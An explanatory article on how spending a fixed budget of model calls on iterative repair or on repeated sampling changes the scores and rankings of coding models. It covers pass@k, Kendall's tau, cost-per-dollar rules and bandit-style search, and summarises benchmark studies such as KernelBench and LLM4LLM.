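# Iterative repair or repeated sampling: how the way a fixed budget of model calls is spent changes the ranking of coding models

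## Two ways to spend a fixed number of model calls

A coding model is a large language model that writes computer programs from instructions in ordinary language. Researchers compare coding models with benchmarks, which are sets of programming tasks with an automatic test of whether each program works. The simplest benchmarks give a model one try at each task and measure the share it gets right. But a developer whose program fails usually tries again, and many benchmarks now allow models several tries.

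When a model's program fails, there are two simple ways to try again. In iterative repair, the model sees the failed program and some description of what went wrong, then writes a new version. In repeated sampling, the model sees only the original request and starts over. Both are test-time strategies, which are rules for allocating computation while a model is in use, without changing its weights.

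Models may not benefit equally from the two strategies. One might be good at reading error messages but write much the same program each time it starts over, while another might ignore error messages but write five quite different programs in five fresh tries. A benchmark that allows only one strategy could favor one of these models over the other, and most evaluations of coding agents allow only the repair loop. Li, Fazzini and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Beaver*, measured how much the choice of strategy affects the ranking of models on broken programs for graphics processors, and found that the order changed.

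### One task, five calls

A call is one request to a model and the model's response. The call budget is the largest number of calls a model may use on one task. An attempt is one complete candidate solution. For a short function, one call produces one attempt.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. One task is to return the sum of the odd numbers in even positions in a list of whole numbers. Python counts positions from zero, so for the list [5, 8, 7, 1] the answer is 5 + 7 = 12. The largest model in the paper, a 12-billion-parameter version of Codex, solved this task with probability 0.17 per attempt. The run below is invented and has a budget of five calls.

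| Call | Prompt in iterative repair | Outcome | Prompt in repeated sampling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The task | Counts positions from one; returns 1 instead of 12 | The task | Counts positions from one; returns 1 instead of 12 |
| 2 | The task, program 1 and its error | Adds all odd numbers; returns 13 instead of 12 | The task | Counts positions from one again |
| 3 | The task, programs 1–2 and their errors | Adds all numbers in even positions; right for this list, wrong for [30, 13, 24, 321] | The task | Correct |
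| 4 | The task, programs 1–3 and their errors | Correct; the loop stops | The task | Missing bracket; does not run |
| 5 | No call | | The task | Correct |

The second fresh attempt repeats the mistake of the first because its prompt contains no warning about it. The third has no warning either, but succeeds by luck. Repeated sampling depends on this luck, so it needs a model whose output varies from call to call. Models normally pick each next fragment of text partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how much. Verma (2026) found in *Try Again, Don't Look Back* that with the randomness turned off, a model returned an identical program every time, which made fresh attempts useless.

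Feedback is the information a model receives after a failed attempt, and studies of repair differ a good deal in what they provide. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave the model only the task, its latest program and the error message. Li and colleagues kept the last four attempts with their feedback. If a program did not compile, the feedback quoted the compiler's error message; if it ran but gave wrong numbers, the feedback listed the size of the errors and some examples. *KernelBench* (2025), a benchmark for writing fast graphics-processor code, could add a profile showing where the program spent its time. Verma also tried telling the model only that the program was incorrect.

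Both strategies need a scaffold, the software around a model that supplies its tools, runs its programs and other commands, assembles the next prompt and determines when to stop. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that 11 combined several control patterns, such as generate-test-repair loops and retries with multiple attempts. Real tools can therefore mix iterative repair with repeated sampling.

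An agent of this kind uses more than one call per attempt, because the model makes a separate call for each step, such as opening a file, running a command, editing a line or running the tests. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared strategies at five attempts per task, but allowed up to 300 model turns within a single attempt. Five attempts could therefore use up to 1,500 calls, compared with five in the table above.

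### What pass@k counts

The checker is the set of tests or the judge that decides whether an attempt is correct. Pass@1 is the share of tasks a model solves on its first attempt. Pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of k attempts.

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k attempts per task and see whether any of them passes, but with small k the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n (they used 200), counted the c correct ones, and computed for each task

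pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no correct one. In the invented sampling run, n is 5 and c is 2. Pass@1 for the task is therefore 2/5, or 0.4, and pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. Pass@5 is 1. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

This formula treats the attempts as interchangeable, and *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists independence between attempts as one of its two critical assumptions. Repair breaks that assumption, since the fourth program in the table depends on the three before it. Studies of repair can instead count the tasks on which some attempt passed within the budget. Li and colleagues call this count pass@k, while Arimbur calls it "cumulative pass@1".

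Counting this way also allows repair to be compared with the right baseline. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, pointed out that repair uses extra calls, so it should be compared with spending the same extra computation on fresh programs. Extra attempts help even when the model learns nothing from them. If a model has a 0.17 chance of solving a task on each attempt, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is about 0.61. A repair loop should be credited only for its improvement over independent attempts with the same budget.

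### Who picks the winning attempt

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of the k attempts passes. A pass@5 of 80% means that for 80% of tasks, at least one of the five programs works. A user would receive a working program that often only if someone could always pick it out from the five.

Chen and colleagues described pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the tests choose the best attempt. Users sometimes have such an oracle. *QEncodeBench* (2026), which tests models on writing small quantum programs, checks every accepted answer by exhaustive simulation, so a user with the same simulator would obtain exactly the pass@k rate. A programmer who wants a new feature often has no complete set of tests, and then needs a selector, a method that picks one attempt to submit without the checker's verdict.

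Selecting one attempt from many can lose much of the benefit of repeated sampling. When Chen and colleagues drew 100 attempts per task from an improved Codex model, using the tests to choose an attempt solved 77.5% of tasks. Choosing the attempt the model had assigned the highest average probability solved 44.5%, not far above the 37.7% from a single attempt. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls this shortfall the generation-verification gap and defines it as pass@k minus the success rate after selection. No selector can do better than pass@k.

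Newer models are better at judging their own work, but still less reliable than tests. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 five independent attempts at each of 89 tasks in a command-line terminal. A single attempt solved about 75% of the tasks. Using the tests to select from the five attempts raised this to 87.1%, while letting the model select raised it to 79.2%, only around a third of the gain.

The checker has a larger role in repair than in sampling. In repeated sampling, it can run after all the attempts have been generated. In a repair loop with test feedback, it runs after every attempt, and its results provide the feedback for the model and determine when to stop. When Wang and colleagues withheld the tests, they had the model reread its previous attempt in the repair loop, then submitted the last version whether or not it was correct. A comparison of the two strategies with a checker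 therefore does not show which is better without one.

### Why equal calls are not equal costs

A call budget is easy to state and enforce, but it is a poor measure of cost. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word, and a repair prompt includes earlier programs and their error messages. Suppose a task description takes 200 tokens, each program 150 and each error message 50. Five fresh calls send 1,000 tokens to the model. Five repair calls with the full history send 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 tokens, or 3,000 in total. With either strategy, the model returns 750 tokens of code.

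The difference widens with longer loops. If the scaffold resends the whole history with each call, total input grows with the square of the number of calls, as *The Harness Effect* (2026) describes for business agents. Providers reduce the cost of this by charging roughly a tenth of the normal input price for text that repeats the start of an earlier prompt. Processing an input token also costs less than generating an output token, which is why *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) counts only output tokens. Still, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the cost of coding agents comes mainly from input tokens, because there are so many of them.

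Early stopping, by contrast, reduces the number of tokens repair uses. Arimbur's repair loop stopped at the first success, while his sampling runs drew five programs for every task. For four models on HumanEval, repair used between 102,000 and 195,000 tokens and sampling between 219,000 and 255,000. His counts suggest that repair used fewer tokens because it made fewer calls, although he attributes the difference to shorter responses. Llama 3.3 70B solved so many tasks in the first round or two that repair needed only 236 calls, against 820 for sampling. Each repair call used more tokens, about 475 against 280.

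Verma let every strategy stop at the first success, and the order of token use reversed. Fresh sampling used 49,000 to 76,000 output tokens across three small models, while repair with test feedback used 55,000 to 129,000. The two studies used different models and counted tokens differently, so the stopping rule may not fully explain the difference, but it clearly matters. A loop can also stop early without success. Li and colleagues ended a repair run if, for example, the model returned its previous program unchanged, and they left any remaining calls unused.

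Model calls also vary in size, partly because reasoning models write long private notes before they answer. Arimbur's totals exclude these notes, and including them would raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's total from 162,000 tokens to about 994,000.

Five fresh calls can run in parallel and take only as long as the slowest one, whereas each repair call has to wait for the previous call and the tests to finish. Olausson and colleagues repeated their comparison measuring the budget in tokens instead of attempts, for both parallel and sequential runs. The overall trends held for the models they tested, but may not hold for others.

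### Scores and ranks

A reversal is a pair of models ranked in opposite orders under the two strategies. Kendall's tau summarizes the reversals across the whole ranking. It is the number of pairs in the same order under both strategies minus the number of reversed pairs, all divided by the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 when the rankings are identical, 0 when as many pairs agree as disagree, and −1 when the rankings are exactly opposite.

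Here are four invented models, with their scores under repair and two imaginary outcomes under sampling.

| Model | Repair | Sampling, outcome A | Sampling, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 42% | 52% | 40% |
| Birch | 41% | 51% | 41% |
| Cedar | 40% | 50% | 42% |
| Elm | 20% | 30% | 20% |

Four models make six pairs. In outcome A every score rises by ten points and no pair reverses, so tau is 1. In outcome B no score moves by more than two points, but Ash, Birch and Cedar end up in the opposite order. Three pairs reverse and three do not, so tau is 0. How much the ranking changes depends on whether the models' scores move together and how close they were to begin with, not just on how far they move. Li and colleagues therefore report both the change in scores and tau.

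Tau treats a swap between models one point apart the same as a swap between models thirty points apart. When there are few models, each swap changes tau a lot, by 0.33 with four models and 0.13 with six. Models with close scores can also swap places without a change of strategy. Arimbur ran Llama 3.3 70B three times on the same opening prompts with randomness turned off, and its first-attempt scores were still 84.1%, 82.9% and 81.1%. A three-point difference is more than enough to reverse the order of Ash and Cedar.

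## What theory predicts about when two models change places

Switching between repeated sampling and iterative repair can change the order of two models even when their scores are too far apart for noise to do so. A model's result depends on its chance of solving a task from scratch and, with repair, also on its chance of fixing a program that has just failed. One model can be better than another at solving tasks from scratch but worse at fixing failed programs.

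### Repeated sampling on one task and on many

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each fresh attempt. Because fresh attempts are independent, the model fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which researchers call coverage, is therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k averages this expression over a benchmark's tasks, each with its own p, so putting the average p into the formula gives the wrong answer. Suppose one model has p = 0.2 on every task, while another always solves the same fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 20%. With five attempts, the first model reaches 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, while the second stays at 20%.

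The formula has diminishing returns in p. Raising p from 0 to 0.2 adds 67 percentage points to the chance of success in five attempts, but raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 adds only 25. Therefore, among models with the same pass@1, those whose chances of success vary least across tasks gain most from repeated sampling.

With many attempts, a model's score depends mostly on the hardest tasks. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that the failure rate on any single task falls exponentially with the number of attempts, k, but the average over a benchmark can fall much more slowly if enough tasks have a chance of success per attempt, p, close to zero. Suppose a model's p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks. The share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), so a sixth remain after five. A model with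 p = 0.5 on every task has the same pass@1 but leaves one task in 32 unsolved after five attempts.

When a coding task has a graded score, such as the speed of a program, the spread of a model's scores matters as well as the average. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, modeled each attempt's score as a draw from a normal distribution. The expected best of N attempts is the mean plus the standard deviation times a factor that grows roughly as √(2 ln N). For five attempts, the exact factor is about 1.16. A model with mean 50 and standard deviation 5 therefore has a higher expected score on a single attempt than one with mean 45 and standard deviation 15, but a lower expected best of five, about 56 compared with 62.

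### Repair as a chain of conditional chances

In iterative repair, the chance of success can change with every call. Let r₂ be the chance that the second attempt succeeds given that the first failed, r₃ the chance that the third succeeds given that the first two failed, and so on. The chance of success within k calls is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃) … (1 − r_k)

If every r equals p, this is the formula for repeated sampling. On a single task, the next repair is better than a fresh draw when its r is larger than p. Over the whole budget, repair is better if the product of the failure probabilities for the calls after the first is smaller than (1 − p)^(k−1), so one very good repair can make up for several poor ones.

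Comparing a model's repair rate with its pass@1 on a benchmark understates the benefit of repair, because the second call is used only on tasks the model has just failed, and these are harder than average for fresh attempts too. In the example where p takes every value equally often, pass@1 is 50%, but a fresh attempt solves only a third of the tasks that the model failed once and a quarter of those it failed twice. A repair rate of 40% on the second call would therefore beat a fresh attempt, despite being below pass@1. For the model that always solves the same fifth of the tasks, fresh attempts never solve a failed task, so any successful repair is a gain.

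The same selection complicates claims that models get worse at repair as a loop goes on. *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025) measured each repair round's success rate on the tasks still unsolved, and Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, fitted an exponential decline to such rates. Selection would produce some decline even if every repair were a fresh draw. Isolating the effect of the loop would require fresh attempts at the tasks it had failed to solve.

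How large r can be depends on what the feedback reveals. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, treat a solution as a chain of n steps. If each step goes right half the time, a fresh attempt at a 20-step solution succeeds about once in a million. Ruling out a wrong early step removes every solution that starts with it, while ruling out a single failed solution hardly helps because so many others begin with the same mistake. They proved that if a model can identify the earliest wrong step reasonably often, the number of attempts it needs grows only polynomially with n. If the feedback exposes only mistakes in the second half of the chain, the chance of a correct first step does not change for the first 2^(n/2) attempts, about a thousand in this example.

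A program built on the wrong algorithm may be a case of this kind, because a failing test shows the wrong output but not the early decision that caused it. The positive result also assumes that the model avoids steps it has identified as wrong, so a model that keeps reproducing its failed program would not benefit.

Unclear instructions also limit what execution feedback can fix. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) studies loops in which the model writes both the program and its tests. Running the tests shows whether they agree with the program, but not whether either matches what the user wanted. The paper's bound on the loop's losses therefore includes a term that execution feedback cannot reduce, which represents the ambiguity in the instructions.

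### A worked reversal

Consider two invented models. Model A solves a task on the first attempt with probability 0.10 and repairs a failed program with probability 0.20. Model B has a first-attempt success of 0.15 but a repair success of only 0.10. With five calls, their chances are:

- Repair, model A: 1 − 0.90 × 0.80^4 = 63%
- Repair, model B: 1 − 0.85 × 0.90^4 = 44%
- Sampling, model A: 1 − 0.90^5 = 41%
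- Sampling, model B: 1 − 0.85^5 = 56%

A wins by 19 points under repair and B wins by 15 under sampling. The order depends on the budget as well:

| Calls | A, repair | B, repair | A, sampling | B, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| 2 | 28% | 24% | 19% | 28% |
| 3 | 42% | 31% | 27% | 39% |
| 4 | 54% | 38% | 34% | 48% |
| 5 | 63% | 44% | 41% | 56% |

With one call there is nothing to repair, so B leads either way. From the second call on, A leads under repair and B leads under sampling, because B's better first attempt counts only once under repair but on every call under sampling. As the budget grows, A therefore needs a smaller advantage at repair to overtake B. B's repair rate is 10%, and A needs a rate above 15% with two calls but only above about 11.3% with five.

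The example assumes that every task is equally hard for a given model, the repair rate is the same in every round, all calls cost the same, neither loop stops before solving the task or using all its calls, and the checker is always right. Equal difficulty is probably the least realistic assumption, and the reversal is sensitive to it. Suppose B could solve only half the tasks from scratch, with probability 0.30 per attempt. Its pass@1 would still be 15%, but its sampling score with five calls would drop from 56% to 42%, almost level with A's 41%. If B always solved the same 15% of tasks from scratch and never any others, its sampling score would stay at 15%, and A would win under both strategies. A higher pass@1 and a lower repair rate are therefore not enough to predict a reversal on a real benchmark.

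### Failure likelihood per dollar

Calls of unequal price need a different yardstick. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, derived one alongside a comparison of agents and independent calls on 216 Codeforces programming problems. Their solver can be anything that succeeds or fails at a known price, such as one fresh call, a five-call repair loop or a whole agent run. For a single task and a large budget, they proved that the best plan is to repeat the solver with the largest value of

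−ln(1 − p) / c

where p is the solver's chance of success and c is its cost. They call this the negative log failure likelihood per dollar.

The proof starts from the fact that, when several solvers run independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their separate failure chances. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum, to which each run of a solver adds −ln(1 − p), where p is the run's chance of success. Maximizing the sum within the budget is a knapsack problem, which involves packing the most valuable items under a weight limit. If fractions of a run are allowed, each dollar spent on a solver adds that solver's ratio of −ln(1 − p) to cost per run, so no mixture can beat spending everything on the solver with the best ratio. Allowing only whole runs changes little when the budget covers many runs, but it can matter a lot with five calls, where a three-call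 solver leaves two calls for something else.

For model A, a fresh call has a value of 0.105, and a five-call repair loop has a value of 0.200 per call. For model B, the values are 0.163 and 0.117. The rule therefore selects repair for A and sampling for B, which matches the table.

A more familiar measure is the cost per success, c/p, the average amount spent rerunning a solver until it works. Dong and Shigida point out that the two measures agree when p is small but diverge for stronger solvers. For example, a solver that costs $1 per run and succeeds half the time has a cost per success of $2. One that costs $2 per run and succeeds 90% of the time has a cost per success of $2.22, which looks worse. But with $2 to spend, at least one of two runs of the cheaper solver succeeds 75% of the time, while a single run of the more expensive one succeeds 90% of the time.

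The rule also gives a condition for an agent to be worth its price. Let an agent run succeed with probability π and cost as much as m fresh calls, each of which succeeds with probability p. The agent is the better buy only if

π ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^m

A repair loop is worth using only if it succeeds at least as often as the fresh calls that the same money would buy. Model A's five-call loop meets this condition if it costs less than about 9.5 fresh calls. In the earlier token example, five repair calls used as many input tokens as 15 fresh calls. If input tokens were the only cost, sampling would be better for A, because 15 fresh calls would succeed 79% of the time, compared with 63% for the loop. The loop could meet the condition again if the pricing also counted output tokens or discounted repeated text.

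Dong and Shigida measured how agent costs grow on a fairly easy Codeforces problem that Claude Sonnet 4 solved in just under 30% of single attempts. The agent's cost rose almost with the square of the number of calls, because its context kept growing. The first few calls were cheap, since the agent used them for simple work such as looking through its directory. At equal cost, the agent's chance of success rose more slowly than that of independent calls. A much harder problem showed similar trends with wider error margins. Two problems and one agent framework are too little evidence to predict the exact growth rate elsewhere.

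When each call in a loop costs more than the last, it becomes worthwhile to stop the loop early and start another. The best loop length is the one that maximizes −ln(1 − π)/cost, where π and the cost both depend on the length. If all calls cost the same, model A should never restart, because each repair is twice as likely to succeed as a fresh attempt. If the second call in a loop costs twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, A's best loop length is only two calls.

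*Failing to Explore* (2026) gives a general condition for when splitting a budget x into n equal, independent runs is better than spending it all on one. If q(x) is the chance that a single run with budget x succeeds, splitting helps when 1 − (1 − q(x/n))^n > q(x). Its theorem assumes that q grows as x raised to a power smaller than one, so longer runs bring diminishing returns. Splitting then helps whenever the budget is below some threshold. For example, if the chance of success grows with the square root of the budget, a run with a 20% chance can be split into four quarter-length runs with a 10% chance each, and the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 34%.

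### Why variation between tasks favors a mixture

The rule of repeating one best solver holds for a single task with known success probabilities. A benchmark mixes tasks that suit different solvers, and usually nobody knows beforehand which solver suits which task. *Scaling LLM Inference with Optimized Sample Compute Allocation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two tasks and two configurations, which are combinations of settings such as model, prompt and temperature. One configuration solves the first task with probability 10% and the second with 1%, and the other does the reverse. Making ten attempts per task with either configuration solves 37.3% of tasks on average, while making five attempts per task with each solves 43.8%.

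The mixture does better because coverage has diminishing returns. Five attempts with the right configuration already have a 41% chance of solving a task, and five more add only 24 points. Giving those five extra attempts to the other configuration raises the chance of solving the other task by much more. If some failures produce useful error messages while others start from a bad plan, dividing calls between repair and fresh starts should help for the same reason.

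On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, Zhang and colleagues found that eight attempts divided evenly among configurations solved 73.3% of problems, a larger share than the best single configuration solved with 512 attempts. Their configurations included different models, so the result doesn't measure what one model gains from mixing repair and sampling. On LiveBench, which covers data analysis, language, reasoning and mathematics, an even split did worse than the best single configuration. A mixture can waste calls on weak configurations unless its proportions suit the tasks.

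### Refining or restarting as a bandit problem

A strategy can also involve choosing after each failure whether to repair or restart. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*, treat this as a bandit problem, in which a gambler facing slot machines with unknown payout rates must divide a limited number of pulls between the machine that looks best and others that might be better. In their method, REx, each program written so far is a machine, and a pull means asking the model to refine that program. A pull succeeds only if the new program passes every test. If it fails, the new program is added as another machine. An empty program is included from the beginning, and refining it means starting from scratch.

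REx chooses among the arms by Thompson sampling. It keeps a probability distribution for each arm's chance of success, draws one random value from each distribution, and pulls the arm with the highest value. For a program that passes a fraction h of the tests and has already had N failed refinements, the distribution is

Beta(1 + C·h, 1 + C·(1 − h) + N)

A beta distribution describes beliefs about a number between 0 and 1, and Beta(a, b) has mean a/(a + b). The constant C sets how much weight the test results carry, and C = 20 worked well across the authors' tasks. The empty program has no test results, so its distribution is simply Beta(1, 1 + N). With C = 20, some typical values are:

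| Option | Distribution | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Refine a program that passes 80% of tests, no refinements yet | Beta(17, 5) | 0.77 |
| Refine the same program after 20 failed refinements | Beta(17, 25) | 0.40 |
| Refine a program that passes no tests, no refinements yet | Beta(1, 21) | 0.05 |
| Start again after 5 failed fresh attempts | Beta(1, 6) | 0.14 |

REx will therefore usually refine a nearly correct program, but start again if its only program passes no tests. Each failure lowers an option's mean, though the random draws leave every option some chance of being chosen. The means are useful for ranking the options but far too optimistic to use as forecasts. REx also starts with the same prior for every coding model, so unless someone tunes C for each model, its initial estimates don't reflect that A is good at repair and B is bad at it.

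Tang and colleagues tested REx with GPT-4 on contest problems, visual puzzles and a software-verification task, allowing up to 300 calls per problem, or 64 for the puzzles. REx matched the best competing methods with about half as many calls on the hardest contest problems and between a fifth and a half as many on verification. It saved no calls on introductory problems, and with the full budget it solved only modestly more problems overall. A fixed plan that generated a set number of programs and then refined each one nearly matched REx on the hardest contest problems, but was the worst method on verification. So even for one model, the best fixed balance between restarting and refining depended on the task.

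*Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a search tree, where repeated sampling grows every branch from the root and iterative repair grows a single chain. Its method, AB-MCTS, uses Thompson sampling at each node to choose between starting a new branch and extending an existing one.

Both methods use test scores to judge which program is worth refining. These scores are a weak guide, because two programs can pass the same number of tests even when one has a single small bug and the other has several that interact. *Make Every Expansion Count* (Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared search methods on 5,001 trees of possible repairs, each containing a working program. Choosing repairs at random took 16.5 revisions on average to find a fix, and AB-MCTS took 14.6. The paper's own method, a small language model that reads the test output, a diagnosis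 of the failure and each proposed edit, took 11.5. Its advantage was smaller with eleven coding models it had not seen in training. With 16 revisions allowed, it solved 84.8% of problems, compared with 83.8% for REx.

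## Same-budget comparisons on self-contained programs

Two models can change places in theory, but whether they do in practice depends on how much they differ in their ability to repair code. Measuring this requires giving the same models the same budget under both strategies. The comparison is easiest on tasks where one call can return a whole program, such as short functions, contest problems and kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors and other AI chips. Li and colleagues designed *CUDABeaver*, in which models get five calls to fix each of 213 broken graphics-processor programs, partly to compare rankings. Most other researchers only wanted to know which strategy works better, though some of their tables also show whether the order of the models changed.

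### Repair against an equal number of fresh programs

Olausson and colleagues ran the first careful test of this kind in 2023. They tested Code Llama 13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval and on 300 problems from APPS, a collection of interview and contest questions. All calls used a temperature of 0.8. The model wrote several programs from scratch, then made one or more separate repairs of each failed program, rather than one long chain of repairs. For each repair, it saw the failed program and the error message, and explained the mistake before fixing it. For example, ten fresh programs with one repair each use up to 20 attempts, so that plan was compared with pass@20. The largest budget was 50 attempts.

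The result depended on how the budget was split between fresh programs and repairs. For GPT-4 on APPS, ten fresh programs with one repair each solved 1.05 times as many problems as 20 fresh programs, while two fresh programs with ten repairs each solved only 0.97 times as many as 22 fresh programs. The other models also did better when they started from more programs, and repairing the same program many times was rarely worth the budget it used. With more programs to start from, at least one is more likely to be close to a correct solution.

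Repair also changed the gap between models' scores. On APPS, it improved GPT-4's score by up to 8% but barely helped GPT-3.5, so GPT-4's lead grew. On HumanEval, the weaker model, Code Llama, gained up to 10%, while GPT-3.5, which already solved almost every problem, gained at most 3%.

Stronger models were better at repair, but they were also better at writing programs from scratch. On APPS, 10.8% of GPT-4's repairs passed the tests, compared with 4.7% for GPT-3.5 and 1.1% for Code Llama. Olausson and colleagues could not predict which skill would matter more on a given set of problems. On harder problems, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 benefited more from repair, while Code Llama benefited less.

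Poor explanations of the bugs seemed to limit repair. When GPT-4 wrote the explanations for GPT-3.5, the share of successful repairs on APPS rose from 4.7% to 11.5%. The researchers also asked 16 people, mostly graduate students, to explain what was wrong with 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. GPT-4's repairs succeeded 52.6% of the time with the human explanations and 33.3% of the time with its own. On a quick reading, 32 of 80 explanations by GPT-4 were clearly wrong, compared with 7 of 80 by people.

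Arimbur argued in 2026 that newer models had overturned part of this result, because even small ones now benefit from repair. All seven models he tested solved more HumanEval problems after four rounds of repair than on the first attempt, with gains of 5 to 17 percentage points. But his loop retries only the failures, so its score can never fall below the first attempt. His smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, still solved fewer problems with repair (76.8%) than when it wrote the same number of programs from scratch (79.9%).

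### Which models changed places

Three studies reported scores for several models under both repeated sampling and iterative repair. Arimbur gave four models five attempts at each HumanEval problem. *KernelBench* gave Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-V3 ten calls per task to rewrite code from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, as faster kernels. Its 250 tasks come in three levels: single operations, short sequences of operations, and complete neural networks. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the 100 second-level tasks to compare ten fresh attempts with ten rounds of repair for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.

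| Study and measure | Repeated sampling | Iterative repair | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arimbur, problems solved | Qwen3 32B 92.7%, Llama 3.3 70B 90.9%, Llama 4 Scout 86.0%, Llama 3.1 8B 79.9% | Llama 3.3 70B 93.3%, Qwen3 32B 92.7%, Llama 4 Scout 89.6%, Llama 3.1 8B 76.8% | 1 of 6 |
| *KernelBench* level 1, faster than PyTorch | DeepSeek-V3 11%, Llama 5% | DeepSeek-V3 13%, Llama 5% | 0 of 1 |
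| *KernelBench* level 2, faster than PyTorch | DeepSeek-V3 14%, Llama 3% | Both 5% | Tie |
| *KernelBench* level 3, faster than PyTorch | DeepSeek-V3 14%, Llama 1% | DeepSeek-V3 22%, Llama 8% | 0 of 1 |
| Zeng and colleagues, correct | Sonnet 4.6 90%, GLM-5 87%, GPT-5.4 75% | All 100% | Three ties |
| Zeng and colleagues, faster than PyTorch | GLM-5 76%, Sonnet 4.6 69%, GPT-5.4 63% | GLM-5 70%, GPT-5.4 64%, Sonnet 4.6 62% | 1 of 3 |
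| Zeng and colleagues, average speedup | GLM-5 1.95×, Sonnet 4.6 1.30×, GPT-5.4 1.23× | GLM-5 1.34×, Sonnet 4.6 1.06×, GPT-5.4 1.00× | 0 of 3 |

*KernelBench* counts a kernel as faster than PyTorch only if it is also correct. Its repair scores come from a loop in which the model saw its previous program along with the compiler and test results.

The table contains two reversals, and neither is reliable. In Arimbur's experiment, Llama 3.3 70B beat Qwen3 by one problem under repair and lost to it by three under sampling. Llama's lead under repair appeared only on the fifth call. Qwen3 was ahead by 92.1% to 90.9% after three calls, and the two were level after four. When Arimbur used a different repair prompt, which asked the models to work out the cause of the error before fixing it, Qwen3 led as it had under sampling, by 97.0% to 96.3% after three calls. These gaps are smaller than the three-point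 spread in Llama's first-attempt scores between runs.

The reversal between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is similarly fragile. Sonnet led by six tasks under sampling and trailed by two under repair, and each score comes from one full run of the benchmark. The order under repair also depends on the speed baseline. Sonnet led 43% to 41% under repair when Zeng and colleagues compared the kernels with the output of PyTorch's own compiler, which is usually faster than ordinary PyTorch.

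The tie on level 2 of *KernelBench* involves a much larger change, because DeepSeek-V3 lost an 11-point lead. Most of this came from DeepSeek-V3's own drop, from beating PyTorch on 14% of tasks under repeated sampling to 5% under repair. Llama gained only two points. With two other forms of repair feedback, DeepSeek-V3 kept a smaller lead on this level, by 7% to 0% when the model saw only its last program and by 6% to 4% when it also saw a profile of running times.

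The paper's conclusion that repair beat sampling in five of six combinations of model and level also depends on the choice of feedback, because it counts whichever of the three forms worked best in each case. With only the last program as feedback, repair won one case, tied one and lost four. With compiler and test results, it won four, tied one and lost one, and adding the profile did not change the count. Repair's advantage in this experiment therefore came mainly from the information gained by running the program.

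Results for a third model in *KernelBench*, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, show that feedback can change the order of models even when the strategy stays the same. On level 3, DeepSeek-V3 led R1 by 14% to 4% when both saw only their last program, and by 22% to 12% when they also saw the test results. When they saw the profile as well, R1 led by 18% to 14%. Level 3 has only 50 tasks, so R1's lead was two tasks. The researchers could not test R1 with repeated sampling because its provider did not let them set the temperature.

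Two of these three studies ran repair and sampling at different temperatures, which could favor either strategy. Arimbur used 0 for repair and 0.8 for sampling. *KernelBench* also used 0 for repair, but sampled at 0.7 with Llama and 1.6 with DeepSeek-V3. A repair loop at 0 can get stuck if the feedback doesn't lead the model to change its program, while a high temperature can make each fresh program less reliable. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), which retested methods for improving generated code, had a similar mismatch, with 0.8 for sampling and 0.2 for single-call methods. It repeated sampling at 0.2 to check whether the extra variety at 0.8 explained sampling's advantage. Neither Arimbur nor *KernelBench* ran such a control.

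On the measures where the ranking changes, Kendall's tau is 0.67 for Arimbur's four models and 0.33 for the three in *LLM4LLM*. Each value comes from a single swap between two models with close scores. Among six of the seven models in *CUDABeaver*, tau is a similar 0.47, but there it reflects four swaps in 15 pairs.

### Correct programs and fast programs

In *LLM4LLM*, repair looks much better for producing correct kernels than for producing fast ones. With ten fresh attempts, the three models produced a correct kernel for 75% to 90% of tasks, and with ten rounds of repair they did so for all tasks. GPT-5.4 was correct on 46% of tasks with a single attempt. If it had a 46% chance on every task, ten fresh attempts would have solved 99.8% of them, but they solved only 75%. Its failures must therefore have been concentrated on tasks that it rarely solved with fresh attempts but could solve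 with the help of error messages.

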